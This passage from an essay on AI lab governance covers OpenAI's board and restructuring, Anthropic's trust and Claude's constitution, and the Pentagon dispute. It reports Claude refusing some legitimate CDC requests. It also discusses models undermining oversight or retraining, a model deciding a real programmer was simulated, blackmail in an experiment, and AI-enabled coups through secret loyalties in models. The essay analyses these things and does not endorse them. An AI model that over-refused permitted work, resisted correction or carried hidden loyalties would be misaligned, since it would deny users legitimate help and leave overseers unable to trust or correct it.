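The board's power may have been what Madison called a parchment barrier, a check that exists only on paper. The directors had the motive and the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, but they could not make anyone work for Shear, his replacement. Many employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that money at risk. The staff's shares helped protect the chief executive from the board, much as members' hopes of office protected the Crown from the Commons in Hume's account of Parliament.

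*The Enlightened Absolutists* (Free Systems, 2026), a political economist's essay that opens with the 2017 email, similarly argues that limits on power last only if the people involved still have reasons to respect them after making the bargain. Parliament could restrain the English Crown after 1688 partly because the Crown depended on it for money. OpenAI depended on Microsoft and other investors for money, and its board had none of its own to offer.

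Alternatively, the board's power may have been adequate and the directors may have used it badly. They gave a vague reason for firing Altman, surprised the company's largest backer and appointed an interim chief executive who did not support them. WilmerHale found that they had acted in haste, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond to their concerns. If they had published examples of Altman misleading them and had a willing successor ready, they might have kept more of the staff.

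The board's bad handling helps explain why it lost so quickly, but better handling would not have changed what the staff stood to lose or Microsoft's ability to hire them. According to the staff's letter, the directors had told managers that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, many of them would have built similar models under a board with no duty to that mission.

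The board's power to dismiss Altman was therefore close to a parchment barrier, at least while the staff supported him. It would probably have worked against a chief executive the staff disliked. This is a serious weakness, because a sensible knave in the job would take care to keep the staff happy.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

In May 2024, the new board set up a safety committee that included Altman (OpenAI, 2024). He left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, became its chair.

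OpenAI then proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California persuaded OpenAI to change the plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

The revised plan took effect in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became a public benefit corporation, which must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists stakes of 26% for the Foundation, about 27% for Microsoft and 47% for staff and other investors. The Foundation keeps control through special shares that let it alone appoint the company's directors.

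| Officeholder | Who appoints them | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|
| Company directors | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board, though not exclusively |
| Chief executive | The company's board | The company's board |
| Foundation directors | The Foundation's board | The Foundation's board |

Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of the restructuring, stresses that the Foundation is not the only party that can remove company directors. A director who sided with the Foundation against shareholders might therefore be less protected than the Foundation's control suggests, though only the Foundation could choose the replacement.

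OpenAI accepted further conditions in an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). The company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety and security. This rule will be hard to enforce, because a director who wants to release a profitable but risky model can argue that the profits will pay for the mission.

The safety committee's power to halt releases is more practical, because outsiders can see whether a model has come out and employees are less likely to resign over a month's delay than over the loss of their chief executive. The committee remains part of the Foundation and can halt a release even when the company's own risk rules allow it. Its chair cannot join the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives the same information as the directors.

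However, most Foundation directors also sit on the company's board, so to remove the company's directors they would have to remove themselves. The American framers barred members of Congress from executive office to avoid this kind of overlap. Altman sits on both boards, so he has a vote on who supervises him. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the Foundation's directors largely defer to him. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The overlap should at least make the Foundation's directors better informed than they would be if they served only on the charity's board.

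The Foundation also has a financial reason to hesitate. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report on the Foundation's assets. If nearly all of that is OpenAI stock, a safety decision that cut the share price by 5% would cost it about $8 billion it could have given away.

The attorneys general are stronger in one respect, because the staff cannot defeat them by moving to Microsoft. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or a loss of its power to appoint directors. California can hire experts to review the plan at the Foundation's expense. But California has its own interests. The same agreement mentions the jobs and tax revenue that OpenAI brings, and its first condition keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state.

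### The lawsuit and the new directors

In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's purpose as a nonprofit. After a three-week trial, a jury in Oakland rejected his claims on 18 May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury found he had missed a three-year deadline to sue and did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises. The judge agreed and said substantial evidence supported the finding. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Musk said he would appeal.

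Musk runs a rival AI company, so he had the money and a selfish motive to hold OpenAI to its promises. Madison wanted rivals to check each other in roughly this way. Musk's suit failed, but it made OpenAI's directors testify in public. Kolter said the safety committee had twice formally requested delays to models and met no resistance, and that it had delayed other models by asking for more information.

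Kolter's testimony is some evidence that the new check works. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) had quoted a critic, Robert Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. The testimony weakens that objection. But the public does not know when or why the committee asked for the delays, so it is hard to tell whether the committee has ever stopped a release that Altman badly wanted.

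The committee's power over releases also did not prevent the July intrusion into Hugging Face, which happened during tests. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that on 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server, and the company resumed its cyber tests three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the safety committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. Its members work part-time, and the campaign found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help them supervise the company.

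Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported in July that David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY had joined both boards. The two men run companies that are important OpenAI customers. A stock market listing, possibly in 2027, would bring in more shareholders who want profits. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation would keep its powers after a listing. The Foundation's board can also give up the Foundation's special shares.

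In September, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its board and safety committee. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. The Foundation now appears to have eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. His appointment seems to meet Delaware's condition that at least two directors serve only the Foundation. California's version requires a "current" director besides Kolter, which could mean someone who was already on the board in 2025. However, a newcomer may well be more independent.

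In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Someone who believes that is probably more willing than most to halt a release. But he and Kolter would need four more votes for a majority of a full Foundation board.

### Protecting the people responsible for safety

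A board willing to supervise a company still needs information about it. Caputo described how safety findings reached OpenAI's board in 2024. A Preparedness Team measured dangerous abilities in new models, and a Safety Advisory Group decided which findings to pass on to management and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, and no rule in the company's published framework protected members from dismissal. The board therefore relied on the chief executive's appointees for the information it needed to supervise him.

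Caputo proposes to protect such people the way American law has protected independent agencies. Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause, such as serious misconduct. The bank pays its costs from interest on government securities, so it does not depend on Congress for funding. These protections make it hard for a president to force the bank to stimulate the economy before an election. At OpenAI, the board would have to approve appointments to the safety group, whose members would have similar protection from dismissal. A separate fund would pay for their work even if the company stopped growing.

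If the safety group had five members with staggered five-year terms, one seat would open each year. A chief executive who wanted a compliant majority would have to wait for three vacancies, spread over at least two years. If all the members rotated yearly instead, the chief executive could replace the whole group within a year.

The same protection would make it harder to remove a bad safety officer. One who hoped for a job at a rival might delay OpenAI's releases, and another might block every model because people rarely blame a safety officer for a product that was never released. In Punjab, freeing procurement officers from their auditors lowered the prices they paid, so a company should not assume that its inspectors are harmless. The protection also depends on who decides what counts as cause for removal. It would be weak if the chief executive decided, and leaving the decision to the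 board would make the safety group dependent on the board's independence.

Caputo accepts that protected safety teams would slow a company down, and notes that American courts have turned against independent agencies partly for this reason. But he argues that companies need such teams more than governments do, because a president's job is to serve the public, whereas a lab's managers also have to make money.

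A company could limit the damage by giving the safety group only the power to delay. For example, the group might be able to hold back a model for 30 days, after which the company could release it unless the Foundation's safety committee extended the delay. A knave in the group could then hold up a useful model for a month, but could not block it for longer without the committee's support. An honest member could use that month to convince the committee to extend the delay.

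If OpenAI had had such a group in 2023, the directors might have had better evidence to show the staff and Microsoft. But the group could not have stopped more than 700 employees from threatening to take jobs elsewhere.

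## Anthropic's trust and Claude's constitution

The OpenAI Foundation alone chooses OpenAI's directors. Anthropic divides that power between its seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds one special share that lets it elect four of the seven directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the arrangements insulate the five trustees from any financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests alongside those of shareholders. Anthropic also trains its Claude models on a constitution under which they should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power.

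### The trustees

Four of the trust's five seats are filled. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

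Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, says the trustees should have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety.

Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board. Shareholders therefore cannot fill the trust with their own candidates. But the founders helped choose the first trustees, and a group that chooses its own members may keep choosing similar people. In *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the legal scholar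 Kevin Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The trust's fifth seat has been empty since August. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, gave it up to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. There is no sign that hopes of a job affected Cuéllar's decisions as a trustee, but in Hume's account the Crown used the same kind of hope to keep members of Parliament loyal. Making trustees wait three years after leaving the trust before they could work for Anthropic would remove the temptation with little downside.

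### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Until then, ordinary shareholders elected two directors and a class of investors elected a third (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). A company owned by the seven co-founders now holds a single new share that carries 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. The founders can use it to choose all three of those directors.

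| Directors | Who elects them | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|
| Three of the trust's four | The trust | Nobody, unless the trust's powers change |
| The trust's fourth, "designated" director | The trust | A board committee, and then Anthropic's employees |
| The other three | Shareholders, with 50.1% of the vote held by the founders | Public shareholders, if the founders cannot agree |

Public investors therefore have little power to demand profits at the expense of safety. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the company, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. However, Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's directors in 2023 either, and its job offers still helped to defeat them. Google and several other shareholders also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, under contracts that give them rights over matters such as unpaid rent. Zinner notes that these rights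 do not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their stake in the company. This weakens their financial motive to release a risky model but not their control. According to Lichtenberg, they could give away 98% of their shares and keep the 50.1% vote, which lapses only after the company has gone 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

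In the filing, Anthropic justifies this power by calling the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That may be true of these seven people, but Hume thought a constitution should not depend on the character of those in power. Anthropic is more cautious about whoever comes next. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that once the founders' special share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, an arrangement companies have long used to slow hostile takeovers.

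### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's majority depends on its designated director. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) explains that when the trust nominates this director, or removes one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold approval and put the decision to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, so she helps vet one of the directors who supervise her. Nasdaq usually requires such committees to be independent of management, but it exempts Anthropic because the trust controls the board.

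Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If the employees rejected every candidate for the designated seat, the trust and the founders would have three directors each. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have broken a tie.

In October, the board was already in that position, although no one had overruled the trust. A director the trust had chosen had resigned in May and the trust had not replaced him, so it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors.

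The employee vote has some merit. Employees know more about the company than the trustees do, and OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that they could undo a board's decision without a formal vote. But employees who own shares can now watch the share price every day, and a cautious director might lower it.

Shareholders may also be able to change the trust itself. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explained that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. When loops examined the charter in October 2026, it contained no way for shareholders to override the trust, so any such power had to be in the unpublished trust agreement.

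A general shareholder vote would now depend on the founders. If changing the trust took 85% of that vote, outside investors could never reach the threshold without the founders, while the founders would need only about 70% of everyone else's votes. The listing would then have protected the trust from investors but made the founders the greatest risk to it.

Even with a secure majority, the trust can influence a model's release only by choosing directors, whereas OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release directly. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule giving Anthropic's board the final say on releases.

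### What the constitution presumes about Claude and Anthropic

Anthropic published the current version of Claude's constitution in January 2026. It explains at length how the company wants its models to think and behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. Much of its tone is trusting, but it includes safeguards in case the model or its maker is a knave.

Anthropic admits in the constitution that its training methods are imperfect, so a version of Claude could have bad values without knowing it. Anthropic therefore asks Claude not to undermine people's legitimate efforts to oversee, correct, retrain or shut down its models. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage the work or try to escape.

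The case for oversight applies even to a Claude with good values, because nobody can yet reliably tell it from one with bad values. Suppose that accepting oversight causes a loss of 1 unit when the model is good, because people sometimes overrule it wrongly, and prevents a loss of 1,000 units when the model is bad. Oversight is then worth having if more than about one model in a thousand is bad. Anthropic acknowledges in the constitution that the losses from accepting oversight may not be small.

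Oversight would be dangerous if the overseer were the knave. The constitution therefore also tells Claude to refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning is that people who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate, and AI could do the work of those who might have refused.

### Hall's charge of enlightened absolutism

In his Free Systems essay, the political economist Andy Hall calls Claude's constitution thoughtful but denies that it is a constitution. He calls the arrangement "enlightened absolutism, written down", because Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces the document and can rewrite it whenever it likes. The company could even retrain Claude to believe that everything Anthropic does is ethical.

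Hall draws a comparison with Frederick the Great of Prussia, who believed in religious tolerance and a free press and wanted to abolish torture. Nothing bound his successors to those beliefs. Likewise, a new chief executive or owner could inherit Claude without sharing the values of the people who wrote its constitution.

Anthropic answers part of this in the constitution. It says that no existing word fitted perfectly, and that it chose "constitution" partly in the sense of what constitutes Claude, as when we speak of a person's constitution. This fairly answers the complaint about the name, but not the one about power. On power, Anthropic says it has internal mechanisms to stop its own official processes from training or using Claude harmfully, and that it aims to strengthen them in ways that help outsiders trust it, though for now outsiders mostly have to rely on Anthropic's own account.

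Hall's criticism that Anthropic still selected its own board members has become weaker since January. Zinner reports that the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the right to elect a majority of the board since February. Hall accepts that an independent trust could enforce a real constitution if Anthropic alone could not dismiss it or rewrite its powers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust seems fairly close to this, but it has no known power over the text of Claude's constitution.

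### An outside board with a 90-day delay

As a first step, Hall proposes an external board of five to seven members to prevent a dictatorship by the company, a government or the AI itself. A contract would guarantee the board access to safety evaluations, release decisions and internal deliberations. The board could delay any deployment by 90 days for an independent review, either by its own vote or after an employee petition. Hall includes employees because engineers may notice dangers that directors miss. If Anthropic would not accept the power to delay, the board could at least warn the public.

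Ninety days is slightly longer than the time between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and its public release of Fable 5. A delay of that length could give defenders time to fix their software. If the board could delay each model only once, a knave on the board could do limited harm.

However, Hall does not say who would appoint the board's members, and a board chosen by Anthropic's executives would be open to the same objection as the constitution. The board's power to delay should also cover important uses inside the company, because a company that wanted to use AI to seize power might never release the model it used.

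Hall replies to people who think ordinary corporate governance is enough because it already restrains drug companies and nuclear operators. Those companies can be sued, regulated or beaten by competitors, but an AI company with a large enough lead might outthink its regulators and outmanoeuvre its competitors. The limits therefore have to exist before it gains that lead. This argument is speculative, but it follows the usual reasoning for taking precautions against irreversible harm.

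Hall's answer to those who say governments should set the limits is that companies often regulate themselves while they wait for laws. He quotes Dario Amodei's view that ordinary corporate governance is "unlikely to be up to the task" of governing AI companies. Holding that view is awkward for Anthropic while it keeps the final decision for itself.

The hardest objection is that a company that restrains itself will lose to rivals that do not. Hall suggests that good limits might attract researchers and customers, and that the first company to adopt outside oversight would pressure the others. If that is not enough, Anthropic could promise that once OpenAI and Google DeepMind each accept a board with the power to halt deployments, it will accept an equivalent one.

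According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic takes a similar position in its filing. It would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would slow AI development only as part of an industry-wide effort. A conditional promise is easy to make and better than none, but it has no effect if every company waits for the others. Hall's weaker board, which could only raise the alarm, would barely slow Anthropic down, so competition is a poor reason to reject it.

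### Can a model's refusal check its maker?

Claude's refusal could stop some knaves inside Anthropic. An executive who wanted help with a coup and had access only to the ordinary model would have to do without Claude's help or get a different model trained. Training takes computing power and skilled staff, so more people would learn of the plan, and one of them might report it.

Refusal does much less to restrain the company as a whole. Anthropic can retrain a model that refuses, and the constitution asks Claude not to resist retraining even if Anthropic's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct. In that case, it asks Claude to stop helping and become passive. The constitution also covers only general-access models, and Anthropic says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

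Anthropic has chosen to take stronger precautions against the model than against itself, which seems right while nobody can verify a model's values. A Claude trained to defend its values against Anthropic would defend bad values just as stubbornly if training had gone wrong. This choice means that protection against Anthropic has to come mainly from people.

Hall's complaint therefore points to the need for a check from outside the company's management. Claude's refusal would be more than a parchment barrier if someone there could find out when it had been trained away and act on it. For instance, Anthropic could be required to tell the trustees about every change to the constitution and every powerful model trained without it. loops reports that the charter in force before the listing already entitled the trust to advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable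 model to someone else.

Outsiders could also test whether the versions of Claude used inside Anthropic still refuse, but a request to help Anthropic overthrow a government would look very much like a test to the model. Records of how the company trained each model would be better evidence, if the trustees had experts to read them.

Claude could also tell the trustees about requests from Anthropic's staff, through a channel like the one that reduced blackmail in Gomez's experiment. Some of its reports would be wrong. Mythos 5 persuaded itself that a real programmer was simulated, and another model might mistake an ordinary sales plan for a coup. The trustees should therefore treat a report as a reason to investigate, not as proof. If they found real misconduct, they could replace directors, although the founders and employees might block them from replacing the designated director.

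### Enforcement from outside the company

In August 2023, the AI Now Institute, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center published *Zero Trust AI Governance*, an early proposal to stop relying on AI companies' promises. The name comes from "zero trust" computer security, in which a system checks every request, even those from inside the network. The three organisations wanted governments to enforce existing laws vigorously, adopt simple rules that leave little room for argument, and make companies prove at every stage that their systems are not harmful.

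Putting the burden of proof on a company is close to Hume's maxim, but it does not remove the need to trust the company. The company knows its model best, and much of the proof would come from tests it ran or paid for. A regulator that could not repeat those tests would still depend on the company's honesty.

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield would start by making sure governments know which models exist. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023), Hadfield, Tim O'Reilly and Cuéllar, who later became an Anthropic trustee, proposed that developers register their largest models and confidentially tell the government how the models were trained and what they can do. Hadfield has also proposed registering AI agents, so that people can trace an agent's actions to someone who is legally responsible.

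Registration could use companies' self-interest as well as restrain it. If customers could lawfully use only registered models, a developer would have to register a model to sell it. But the developer could leave a dangerous ability out of the model's description, and a company that kept a model for its own use would lose no customers by not registering it.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would test the most advanced models, and developers would have to take part and give the department the information it requested. A developer that refused could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

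However, the department could not block a model just because it did badly in the tests. A developer that had cooperated fully could read an alarming report and release the model the next day. The bill would therefore depend on the developer's good will at the point where a knave would be most dangerous, unless Congress or the public acted on the report. The bill would still prevent the developer from hiding the danger from the government.

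The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of yearly sales. For a company with $50 billion in sales, that would be $1.5 billion, so losing access to the market would probably be the greater threat.

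The Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model. They carry out their own risk assessments and report their own serious incidents, so the Commission may not know that it should test a model until something has gone wrong. If the Act's research exemption covers unreleased models, a developer could also avoid the Commission's oversight of its most dangerous model by not releasing it.

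## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

In 2026, Anthropic tried to keep two limits on what the US military could do with Claude. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, responded by labelling the company a risk to national security.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed work such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision. The Pentagon had accepted such limits for two years. During that time it gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance and a contract worth up to $200 million, and recorded no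 concern that the company might be a security risk.

### From a contract term to a blacklist

In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 24 February, the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, the department would label Anthropic a supply chain risk, or it might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the order, later pointed out that the department was treating Anthropic as a danger to national security in the first threat and as essential in the second.

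Amodei refused on 26 February, having repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The government then took four measures.

| Measure | What it required | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump's order, 27 February | Every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's products | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's order, 27 February | Military contractors must end all business with Anthropic | Lin blocked it |
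| Designation under a 2010 procurement law | The department must exclude Anthropic from national security systems | Lin set it aside on 27 August |
| Designation under a 2018 supply chain law | The department and its contractors must remove Claude from its systems | An appeals court upheld it on 25 September |

Lin found that the measures before her were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The department dropped its claim that Anthropic could disable Claude mid-operation and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. That left it arguing mainly that it could not trust the company. Yet the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Emil Michael, the official who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

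The appeals court in Washington, applying the broader 2018 law, ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the legal definition of a risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority thought that Anthropic's shaping of Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version was enough to meet that definition. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the law as covering only deliberate subversion.

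On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would agree. The administration is not united either. In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

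### Whom each side distrusts

Anthropic's limit on surveillance guards against officials who abuse powers they lawfully hold. Amodei told the department that AI makes surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, data brokers sell the locations of millions of phones. An official who bought this data would once have needed thousands of analysts to read it, but a model could compile a file on everyone who attended a protest, and each step might be legal. Current officials may not want to do this, but a contract also binds their successors. Antifederalists worried about successors too when they opposed standing armies.

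Amodei's main argument for the limit on autonomous weapons was that Claude was not yet reliable enough, so an honest commander could kill the wrong people by trusting it. The limit therefore does not depend on anyone being a knave.

The department distrusts the supplier. Voters can't remove Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as they can a president, and a company that can forbid one lawful use can later forbid another. A future chief executive who opposed a war might decide that "mass surveillance" included intercepting calls in order to protect troops, and soldiers might discover the restriction only when they needed the intercepts. In the appeals court's opinion, quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

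Two incidents added to the department's distrust. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a limit. An Anthropic executive also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company did not object to the use. Even so, a commander could reasonably dislike depending on a supplier's permission during a battle.

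Thayer (2026) argues the department's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

This is a good argument for buying from someone else, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but a much weaker one for punishing the company. A supplier's refusal is a mild check, because the government can find another supplier. But if refusing can cost a company billions of dollars, the next supplier is less likely to refuse. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

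The majority's reading of the 2018 law resembles Hume's maxim because it judges suppliers by what they could do, regardless of their motives. But the majority did not apply the same test to the secretary. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument, made in its petition, that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. When the court declined to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the needs of a military at war against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That comparison leaves out the harm to the public if suppliers become afraid to refuse.

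The meaning of "all lawful uses" also depends on who decides what is lawful. In practice, the department's own lawyers decide first, and people under secret surveillance seldom learn enough to sue.

### What other labs accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government broke with Anthropic. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI said it had kept red lines against mass domestic surveillance and against directing autonomous weapons. However, the contract allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the model from independently directing weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so relaxing the rules later would not loosen the contract. The company soon added a clause against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

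OpenAI also said that it would run the models in the cloud, keep control of its safeguards and involve staff with security clearances. If that works as described, OpenAI has a better chance than Anthropic of noticing a breach. In an internal memo, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater", but he was criticising a rival that had just won the business his company lost.

In April, Reuters cited a report by The Information that Google had accepted weaker terms. Its agreement reportedly allows use for "any lawful government purpose". It also says the military should not use the models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Without a way to notice or stop a breach, Google cannot enforce that clause.

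Outsiders have had to compare these terms largely from companies' summaries and press reports. The Intercept sued for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic. In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) writes that the records show a close relationship.

### Who can check a limit on a classified system

Anthropic could not enforce its own limits, which Lin's order describes as purely contractual. Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. The government version of Claude records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitoring software cannot block anything.

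These facts were Anthropic's best defence in court, because a company cannot sabotage a model during a battle if it has no access to it. But they also mean Anthropic would learn of a breach only if someone in the government or at a contractor reported it.

A limit trained into the model would be harder to ignore. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A military model could refuse surveillance requests in the same way. But the department fears such refusals, and they would sometimes block legitimate work, as they did at the CDC. The department also tests each new version before installing it, so it could reject one that refused too much.

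The war on Iran showed how little a supplier may know about how its model is used. The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February, the day after Trump ordered the department to stop using Claude within six months. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reports that Maven, a targeting system made by the software company Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time.

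One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November.

In June, The Next Web reported that Amodei did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. He said that a human makes the final decision, and Fox News reported that the military says the same. Neither statement shows whether Claude suggested the school as a target, summarised the intelligence about it or had no role in the strike.

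Even if Claude did suggest the target, the strike may not have broken Anthropic's limit, because a person approved it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Several teams working at once would have had more time for each target, but people who approve long lists tend to stop reading them closely, as Anthropic found when its testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. An investigator would need to know what Maven showed the officers and how long they looked at it to judge whether their approval was a real check.

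The department's inspector general could examine those records and report breaches to the congressional committees that oversee the military. Anthropic would gain no veto over operations, and officers would not have to call the company during a battle. But Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025. An inspector meant to restrain a knavish administration would need the kind of protection from dismissal that Caputo proposes for safety teams.

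### Why rulers have needed other people

The dispute over contracts reflects a broader worry about what happens when rulers need fewer people. Hume described the traditional check on rulers in another essay, *Of the First Principles of Government*. He wrote that an Egyptian sultan or Roman emperor could drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". For instance, when Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

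Suppose a coup needs 50 officers, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that none of them does is about 8%. If AI did enough of the work that the plotters needed only five officers, the chance would be about 77%.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help people seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. The leader of an AI company could build secret loyalties into models that pass the military's security tests and later help with a coup. Or a small group could keep the most capable models to itself and use them for planning, persuasion and hacking until the group was strong enough to take over.

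The danger of secret loyalties partly supports the Pentagon's fear that a supplier could tamper with a future version of its model, although Lin found no reason to think Anthropic would. But making Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" would not help, since a company that planned to betray the government could sign any contract. Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties and buying critical systems from several independent suppliers. The second recommendation gives the Pentagon a reason to use OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, and to avoid driving any supplier away.

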